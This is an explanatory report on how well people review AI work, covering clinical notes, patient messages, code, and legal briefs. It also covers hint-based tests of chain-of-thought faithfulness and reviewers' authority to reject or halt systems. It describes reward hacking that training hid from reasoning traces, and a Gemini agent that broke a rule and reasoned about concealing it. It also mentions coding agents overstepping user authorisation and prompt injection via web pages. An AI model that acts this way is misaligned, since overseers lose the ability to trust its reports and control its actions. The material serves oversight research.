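A single success may therefore be enough to restore a reviewer's trust. If so, occasional failures may not keep people careful, because most of an AI system's work may be sound. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more catches would have tripled their rate. The two groups also faced different mixes of tasks, which varied greatly in difficulty. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but having so few cases limits how well the adjustment can correct for it.

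Across all the tasks, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. Even this comparison is confounded, because everyone had already seen one visible failure before the second round began. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the evidence for short-lived alertness as only suggestive, which seems right.

### Patient messages with planted errors

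A doctor who reviews a drafted message usually has no automatic test to run. A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, shows how doctors manage without one. According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts were flawed.

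Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four flawed drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

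At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of these errors, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it and still sent the mistake.

The draft about the sick child shows how reviewers can miss an omission when the surrounding advice is sound. What it said about stomach viruses may well have been accurate, but it did not tell the parent that the child needed urgent care. Five of the 20 physicians noticed the omission.

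These physicians did not show the imbalance between omissions and wrong statements found in AI judges, but four errors are too few to draw a conclusion. The wrong statements were also hard to spot, because outdated vaccine advice reads like current advice, and a doctor who has not kept up with the guidance has no reason to question it.

The simulation cannot show how many bad messages reach real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes three studies of working systems in which staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. A doctor in a clinic can ignore a poor draft and write a reply from scratch, which avoids the draft's errors even if the doctor hasn't noticed them. But flawed drafts may be rarer in practice than the simulation's four in 18, which would give doctors less reason to stay alert. In a study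 of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, also covered by the review, about 7% of AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

### What AI-written clinical notes leave out

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Omissions are common in these drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 draft notes on their own patients.

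Accidental omissions appeared in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and material that the AI had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Most errors were mild, but 5.3% of the drafts had one that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft, for example, left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

The physicians who rated these drafts would also have to notice omissions in ordinary work. Any omission they missed was not counted, so 18% may be too low.

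In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used transcripts instead of doctors' memories. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, had one AI model search the notes for errors, and kept only the errors that other models tried and failed to refute. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one such error. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained the advice without the diagnosis.

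Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues argue that such differences can come from the standard the auditors apply. When they told the same AI model to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%.

Omissions are hard to judge partly because a good note leaves things out on purpose. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. A reviewer who notices that something is missing must therefore still decide whether it belongs in the note. The audit also found one invented procedure, which every physician except the least experienced removed.

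In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries with the source documents and highlight important content missing from the summaries. Without help from software, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

That estimate is based on only 38 reviews. An AI model also decided which missing sentences were important, and clinicians do not always agree with it or with one another. Still, routine review probably finds a smaller share, because these reviewers had explicit instructions to look for gaps and time to do it. In simulations covered by *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

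The same review includes a more encouraging study, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not apply to fluent notes with a fact missing, because a misheard word often makes a sentence odd, which gives the reader a reason to stop. However, clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said that missing clinical details often prompted their edits.

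A doctor who signs a note on their own consultation also has an advantage over the clinicians in the summary experiment, having been in the room. In the California pilot, the median gap between the visit and the physician's assessment was about four hours. A doctor who leaves a day's notes until the evening has more consultations to keep apart, and may no longer remember a detail missing from a morning patient's note.

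Invented statements can be more dangerous than omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences and invented 1.47% of note sentences. The researchers classed 44% of the inventions as potentially causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Reviewers who look only for missing facts would therefore neglect errors that are rarer but more likely to cause major harm.

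### Why confidence and activity are poor signs

Reviewers can miss a defect and still feel confident. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence after each task on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which they had missed a silent defect. Seeing their results made them better at finding defects but did not noticeably lower their confidence, which averaged 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

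After the message simulation, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one message with an error.

Asking programmers how thoroughly they had checked worked better than asking how confident they were. Sixteen programmers each caught one of two silent defects, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who generally rated themselves low.

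Managers who monitor what reviewers do could mistake activity for careful review. The programmers went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks and still missed most of the defects. Those who caught a defect did not type faster or move the mouse more. They spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that measures diligence by keystrokes would not count that time. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

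Time spent is more informative, but it needs careful interpretation. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so not all of it reflects more careful checking. The time needed also depends on the task. The 12 people with the billing defect took 6.1 minutes on average and nine caught it, while those with the back-to-back classes defect took 8.7 minutes and only one caught it. Many of the reviews that missed a defect would still have met a minimum review time.

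Counting edits has the same weakness. In the California pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. Many of those notes may have been good, since physicians reported no problems in about two thirds of the notes they rated. The average share of words that individual physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that range may reflect differences in writing style, and the message simulation showed that a doctor can rewrite a draft and still keep its worst mistake.

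Ontario's auditor general found that all 20 AI scribes approved for purchase had made at least one error in testing, such as leaving out details about mental health, JMIR reported. Physicians objected that doctors are expected to review the notes and that the tests dated from 2024. But the software did not require users to confirm that they had checked a note, and the auditor recommended making this confirmation mandatory, according to CP24 (2026).

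A confirmation button may remind a hurried doctor to read the note. It would also create a record of clicks, including those made in good faith by doctors who read the note but missed the gap.

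## Reviewing without sight of the model's reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can show a reviewer an error that is hard to find in the finished work. In the programming experiment, for instance, a trace might have mentioned treating refunds as cancellations, and a programmer who read that would have known what to test.

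Four obstacles commonly keep reviewers from seeing a model's reasoning. The company may hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary. The trace may not mention what determined the answer. The full record may be too long to read. The model's report on its own work may leave out what went wrong. Each obstacle needs a different remedy. For example, publishing whole traces helps a reviewer who had only a summary, but it doesn't make the traces more accurate, and it gives the reviewer more to read.

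### Hidden and unwritten reasoning

Companies decide how much of a model's reasoning trace their customers see. Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models, used to display Gemini's reasoning in detail. When the detail disappeared, developers protested in a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, which drew more than 100 comments. A reviewer who sees only a summary depends on whatever wrote it. A 50-word summary of a 3,000-word trace can easily omit the one line about a failing test that the model gave up on.

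Google Cloud lets developers choose how much a Gemini model reasons before it answers. At the lowest setting, the model reasons in as few tokens (words or parts of words) as possible. A reviewer may therefore have little reasoning to check because a developer wanted quick, cheap answers.

Some reasoning also never becomes text. A language model makes internal calculations before each word it writes, and these can be enough to solve an easy problem, much as a person can add small numbers without paper. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its "thinking" visible. The technique, recurrent depth, repeats some of the internal calculations before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety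 experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes fears that this is a step towards models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping traces interpretable.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence, not their architecture. Later research by the company suggests that both can matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without writing anything down when they were better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, could increase the model's control over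 what its trace contains. OpenAI concluded that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, though it called its two measures imperfect proxies.

A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a short trace whether the task was easy or the model did the hard part without writing it down.

### How to test whether a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. Researchers can't directly observe what influenced a large model, so they introduce an influence themselves and check whether the trace reports it. The test has four steps.

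1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, count it as influenced.
4. Check whether the new trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. Researchers ask again and add that a professor believes the answer is C. The model now answers C, and its reasoning trace gives a chemical argument for C without mentioning the professor. A reviewer who reads this trace will check the chemistry, unaware that the model answered B before it saw the professor's opinion.

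In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 publicly downloadable models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. One kind only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and rarely changed the model's answer. The other five changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

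| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

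The traces most often disclosed hints that involved breaking rules and least often disclosed social pressure. This is a problem for human review because reviewers often apply social pressure themselves. A caseworker might ask an AI system to check a claim and add that the claimant looks ineligible. If the system agrees partly because of that remark but its trace cites only the regulations, the caseworker will mistake its answer for an independent opinion. Young did not test such requests, but the hint that gave a professor's opinion is similar.

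The rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The figures above come from an AI judge that assessed whether the argument in the trace relied on the hint. Young also tried a method that first searched for keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of AI judges. On the same cases, that method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. So the traces nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Even a careful reader who saw the mention wouldn't know that the opinion had changed the answer.

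This sensitivity also makes it hard to say whether models are improving. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could change a model's answers without leaving any sign in its explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used the six kinds of hint that Young later adopted, and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but the hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard and the model may have changed in the meantime, so the higher rate is weak evidence of progress.

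The test may wrongly count some traces as misleading. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for other reasons, and in those cases a trace that omitted the hint was not misleading. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant, so a high score does not show that a trace would disclose a misleading example in the training data or a mistaken note in a patient's file.

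Another approach is to tamper with the trace itself and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting traces short or adding mistakes. They found that the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. When it hardly depends on the trace, a reviewer learns little about the answer by checking the reasoning, whether or not they find a flaw.

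### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

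Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces over the course of the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

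A safety team that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the behaviour had apparently got worse. Training could penalise a shortcut only if the trace discussed it, so it favoured traces that didn't mention shortcuts.

A reviewer who relied only on the traces could have caught at most the shortcuts mentioned in them, which were 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as their signs did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Even a reviewer who caught every mentioned shortcut would then have missed about 11 at the start and about 46 at the end.

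This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the percentages do not measure how often Gemini's traces omit shortcuts today. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because in a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the traces, mentions of hacking were about as common at the end as at the start.

Keeping penalties away from traces may not be enough to avoid the problem. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial settings. When researchers penalised a model for admitting in its *final output* that it had completed a task by a form of cheating, the admission disappeared from its reasoning too. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models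 learned to cheat while their traces described honest attempts to do the task.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. It found that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, puts the share at several per cent and thinks the mistake did little damage at the models' current level of ability.

A trace that describes a shortcut gives the reader good reason to inspect the work, but finding no mention of one is only weak reassurance. The reader usually can't tell how the company trained the model.

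### Records too long to read

Even a complete and faithful trace helps only if someone reads it. In Young's experiment, the median trace for a single multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. At roughly three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need between 2.5 and 12 minutes to read one.

Longer traces weren't more trustworthy either. The model with the longest traces had a faithfulness rate of 56.9%, while one with a median trace length of only 951 tokens reached 84.9%.

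An agent's record is even harder to follow. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that a supervisor would have to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the instructions it passes to each tool, its plans and the messages between different parts of the system. The agent produces all this faster than a person can read it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

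People respond by finding something shorter to read. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves a lot of time and works as long as the agent keeps to the plan. But the plan is written before the work starts, so it can't include a tool that failed halfway through or the repair the agent improvised. The developer has to rely on the agent's final report to learn about those.

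### Reports that leave out failures

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of such a report. Its author ran a currency-conversion agent built on Google's Gemini 3 model. The instructions quoted in the post required the agent to leave all arithmetic to a separate tool, and to stop and tell the user if any tool seemed to be malfunctioning.

When a tool gave an unexpected response, the model identified the relevant rule in its trace and noted that it could comply by declining to continue. It broke the rule anyway and did not disclose this in its report to the user. The trace also contained reasoning about how to conceal the violation. A user who saw only the report would have had no reason to question the conversion.

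This is one agent in one constructed situation, but Young's results show a similar gap on a larger scale. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more innocent explanation for some of the gap is that the question asked for an answer, not an account of how the model reached it, but the reviewer is equally uninformed either way.

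*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested disclosure more directly. The researchers inserted a fragment into a model's reasoning that told it to leave out something it would normally include. One fragment ruled out Einstein because fringe scientific groups had adopted his name, and another gave hatred of humans as the reason. The fragments changed what the models wrote, but the models did not mention them. A reviewer who asks a model why Einstein is missing may therefore get a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the omission.

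Given these results, hiding the trace is more harmful. A trace has faults, but it often contains information that is missing from the answer and the final report.

### Does seeing more reasoning improve review?

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people judge a machine's suggestions better when they see reasons for them. Most of these experiments used highlighted words or short texts written for the user, not the long traces of current models, so they are an indirect guide to how much of a model's reasoning reviewers should see.

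In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether product reviews were positive and answer law school admission test questions, both with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the system's suggestions, whether those were right or wrong.

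This can look like success. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, 80 of which are right, and explanations make the reviewer more willing to accept all of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected (of 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions in total | 74 | 79 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
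| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The explanations have mainly made the reviewer more likely to accept the model's suggestions. Because most suggestions are right, the reviewer makes more correct decisions but catches fewer errors. The reviewer's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones hardly changes. An organisation could have achieved much the same effect more easily by telling people to trust the system.

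Fluent written explanations can be especially persuasive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check factual claims, some with search results and others with explanations from a language model. Those who read the explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, though people still did no better than with search results. Mitchell and colleagues cite related findings that people take a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

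Explanations did help when they made a suggestion easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some explanations were routes drawn on the maze. Following a drawn route takes far less effort than solving a hard maze, and on hard mazes people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had these explanations. When explanations were harder to follow, people accepted more wrong answers.

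Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret this as people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. People check when it takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves, or when a correct answer is worth enough to them. On this view, many explanations fail because reading and testing them takes as much work as solving the problem. A maze is an unusually favourable case because the picture contains everything needed to verify the route. Few professional decisions come with all the information needed to verify them.

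Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a wider review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often fail to make their decisions more accurate. Both technically demanding and oversimplified explanations could reinforce misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Complacency fell when people put more effort into verification.

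One exception is the study of uncrewed vehicles, in which more information about the aid helped people use it accurately. It seems useful to distinguish reasons that a reviewer can check from reasons that the reviewer can only find convincing. "The patient has no relevant allergies" is the second kind until the draft cites the entry in the record. A long reasoning trace contains many statements that aren't linked to evidence, and checking them all can take longer than redoing the task.

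### Why Anthropic's classifier does not read the agent's messages

Automated reviewers can also do worse with more to read. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a language model classifier that decides, in place of the user, whether a coding agent may carry out an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, such as commands, but not the agent's messages or tool results, such as the contents of a file or web page.

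Anthropic compared this design with alternatives. When the classifier also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. When it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for, so the user's messages were worth including.

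Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision, as it might if the agent wrote that a file was certainly its own to delete. But the comparison added the messages and the tool results at the same time, so it cannot show whether persuasion, length or distracting material caused the decline. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the decline, and in a set of 52 a single extra miss changes the rate by almost two percentage points.

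Anthropic also had a security reason for leaving out the tool results. A web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, and the classifier can't follow instructions on a page it never receives. But the classifier then has less information about where the agent got its details. If the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

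In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking in programming tasks. Monitoring the model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

The two findings may be compatible because the monitors were looking for different things. A model that exploits a flawed test may write down its plan to do so, which gives the monitor strong evidence of intent. An overeager agent has no such plan because it is trying to help. Its messages look like reasonable problem-solving, so a monitor that reads them finds arguments for allowing the action. Anthropic regards its classifier and trace monitoring as complementary.

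Neither result settles what human reviewers should see. The classifier judges only the text it receives, while a person can open the file, ask a colleague or remember that the job belongs to another team. A person may also need the agent's explanation to understand an obscure command. But people skim long records, tire of them and are prone to anchoring, so the agent's messages could mislead them more than they mislead software. Researchers could test this by showing people the same proposed actions with and without the agent's messages and comparing catch rates and false alarm rates.

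## Unclear authority to reject, change or stop

A reviewer may find an error but be unable to act on it. Their options depend on their decision rights, meaning their recognised power to approve, change, reject, halt or escalate a piece of work. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to recommend how much to pay on each claim, and caseworkers review the recommendations.

| Decision right | What it lets the caseworker do | What can happen without it |
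|---|---|---|
| Approve | Let the recommendation take effect | Sound decisions wait for somebody else |
| Change | Correct the amount and pay the claim | The caseworker must accept a flawed decision or start again |
| Reject | Set the recommendation aside | The flawed decision takes effect despite the objection |
| Halt | Stop the system from handling more claims | The same error recurs in other people's claims |
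| Escalate | Pass the claim to someone with more authority or expertise | The caseworker has to guess |

An employer can grant some of these rights without the others, such as letting caseworkers reject recommendations but not stop the system. Suppose the system misreads the income of self-employed people, and ten caseworkers each get five such claims a day. A caseworker who notices the error can reject five recommendations, but the other 45 go to colleagues who may not notice it. To protect those claimants, somebody has to stop the system from handling self-employed income.

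Escalation needs a rule for what happens while the decision is pending. If a recommendation takes effect after 48 hours unless someone objects, sending it to a manager who is on holiday amounts to approving it.

Reviewers want to know what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers and had to work out their own approach. Many checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. One of the four needs that emerged was a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks. The workshops recorded what participants said they needed, so they can't show how much a clearer role would improve error detection.

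### Power that reviewers seldom use

Some reviewers are appointed to oversee a system but have no power to change how it is used. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

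Other reviewers have a power that their managers don't let them use. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different levels of support. Under the official rules, advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

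Spain's VioGén system is harder to interpret. Police use it to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) describes how officers ask the woman a series of questions and enter her answers into the software, which produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score affects how much protection she gets, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest.

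Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén risk score if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites the same figure as a sign that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and let it replace their own judgement. Eticas also found it unclear who is responsible for the final decision. When responsibility is unclear, an officer may find it safer to leave the score alone, since raising it means disagreeing with the official method and committing scarce police time.

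But 95% is an approval rate, so it can't show whether officers raised the right scores. To find out, someone would have to compare the original scores, the officers' changes and what later happened to the women.

*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that the Spanish government had not published comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. Eticas therefore audited it from outside, relying partly on interviews. Ministry sources told the Spanish news site elDiario.es that the audit "lacks academic rigor", because it rested on 31 interviews when police had carried out more than five million risk assessments. That is a fair objection to generalising from the interviews, but it would be more persuasive if the ministry had let outsiders examine the assessments.

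The 95% figure is also more than a decade old, and the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025. The figure is evidence that officers seldom used their power to disagree at the time, but it is weak evidence of what they do now.

### Pressure to agree with nH Predict

Reviewers may also have real power but face negative consequences for using it. A disputed example comes from naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It works for Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

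An algorithm called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates how long they will need to stay in a nursing home. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers who follow these patients. Each case manager's target in 2022 was to keep patients' total days within 3% of the algorithm's estimate. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%.

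This leaves case managers little room. One whom Ross and Herman observed had 27 patients, and the algorithm estimated a 17-day stay for one of them. If that were the average, the estimates would total 459 days. A 3% margin would allow almost 14 extra days across all 27 patients. A 1% margin would allow fewer than five, so a single patient who needed another week would put the case manager over the target unless others left early.

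Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, an occupational therapist, said the company had fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this target. Case managers who disagreed with the software reportedly risked losing their jobs, while a Cigna doctor who did so would mainly have lost time.

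UnitedHealth said that naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives employees incentives to deny it. It said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes who can approve and deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, the company's term for the case managers, can approve care and refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. Only the medical directors can deny coverage, and the company says they do so by applying Medicare's criteria to each patient, without relying on nH Predict.

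The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The coordinator then either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. If a target discourages coordinators from approving more days, they would refer more patients to physicians around the predicted date, even if no physician saw the prediction. The algorithm could therefore affect who loses coverage without denying any coverage itself. Ross and Herman also describe a 2019 case, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, in which a naviHealth medical director did cite the estimate when asserting that a patient no longer qualified.

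Patients' families sued in 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed two contract claims to continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to produce documents, granting the families' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

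In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group still denies liability and opposes treating the case as a class action. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Pressure can also influence reviewers without any threat to them individually. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from a biased one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare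 recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued.

### Two law firms and 27 citations

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at the other, who used it in the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations, according to a special master's sanctions order for the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025). The lawyers who received the outline did not know it had been prepared with AI and did not ask.

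About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, discovered this because the argument interested him and he tried to read the decisions. When he asked about two he could not find, the lawyers removed only those two and sent the brief back the same day, with about half a dozen of the AI's errors still in it.

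The special master refused to consider the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He also denied the client's requests in the document dispute, although he stressed that she was not at fault.

The order does not establish what each lawyer assumed, but the handover made it easy for the citations to go unchecked. A lawyer who gets legal research from a colleague will normally expect the colleague to have read the cases. The colleague, who has sent only an outline, may expect whoever writes the brief to check it. Both expectations are reasonable.

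Two reviewers should catch more errors than one. If they work independently, with catch rates of *C*₁ and *C*₂, then

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − *C*₁)(1 − *C*₂).

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, together they will catch 51%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone. These figures also assume that the reviewers miss errors independently. If neither looks up citations, for example, adding the second reviewer won't help catch false ones.

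In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The crews were just as likely to overlook problems the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. The crews knew they were working together and shared the same displays, whereas the lawyers in *Lacey* worked at different firms, and some did not know there was AI output to check.

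### What the agent itself may do

A reviewer checking an agent's actions needs to know what the user has authorised. A command to delete files may be what the user wanted or a serious overstep, depending on an instruction given an hour earlier.

The classifier that Anthropic built to approve its coding agent's actions let through about nine of the 52 overreaching actions in the company's test, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

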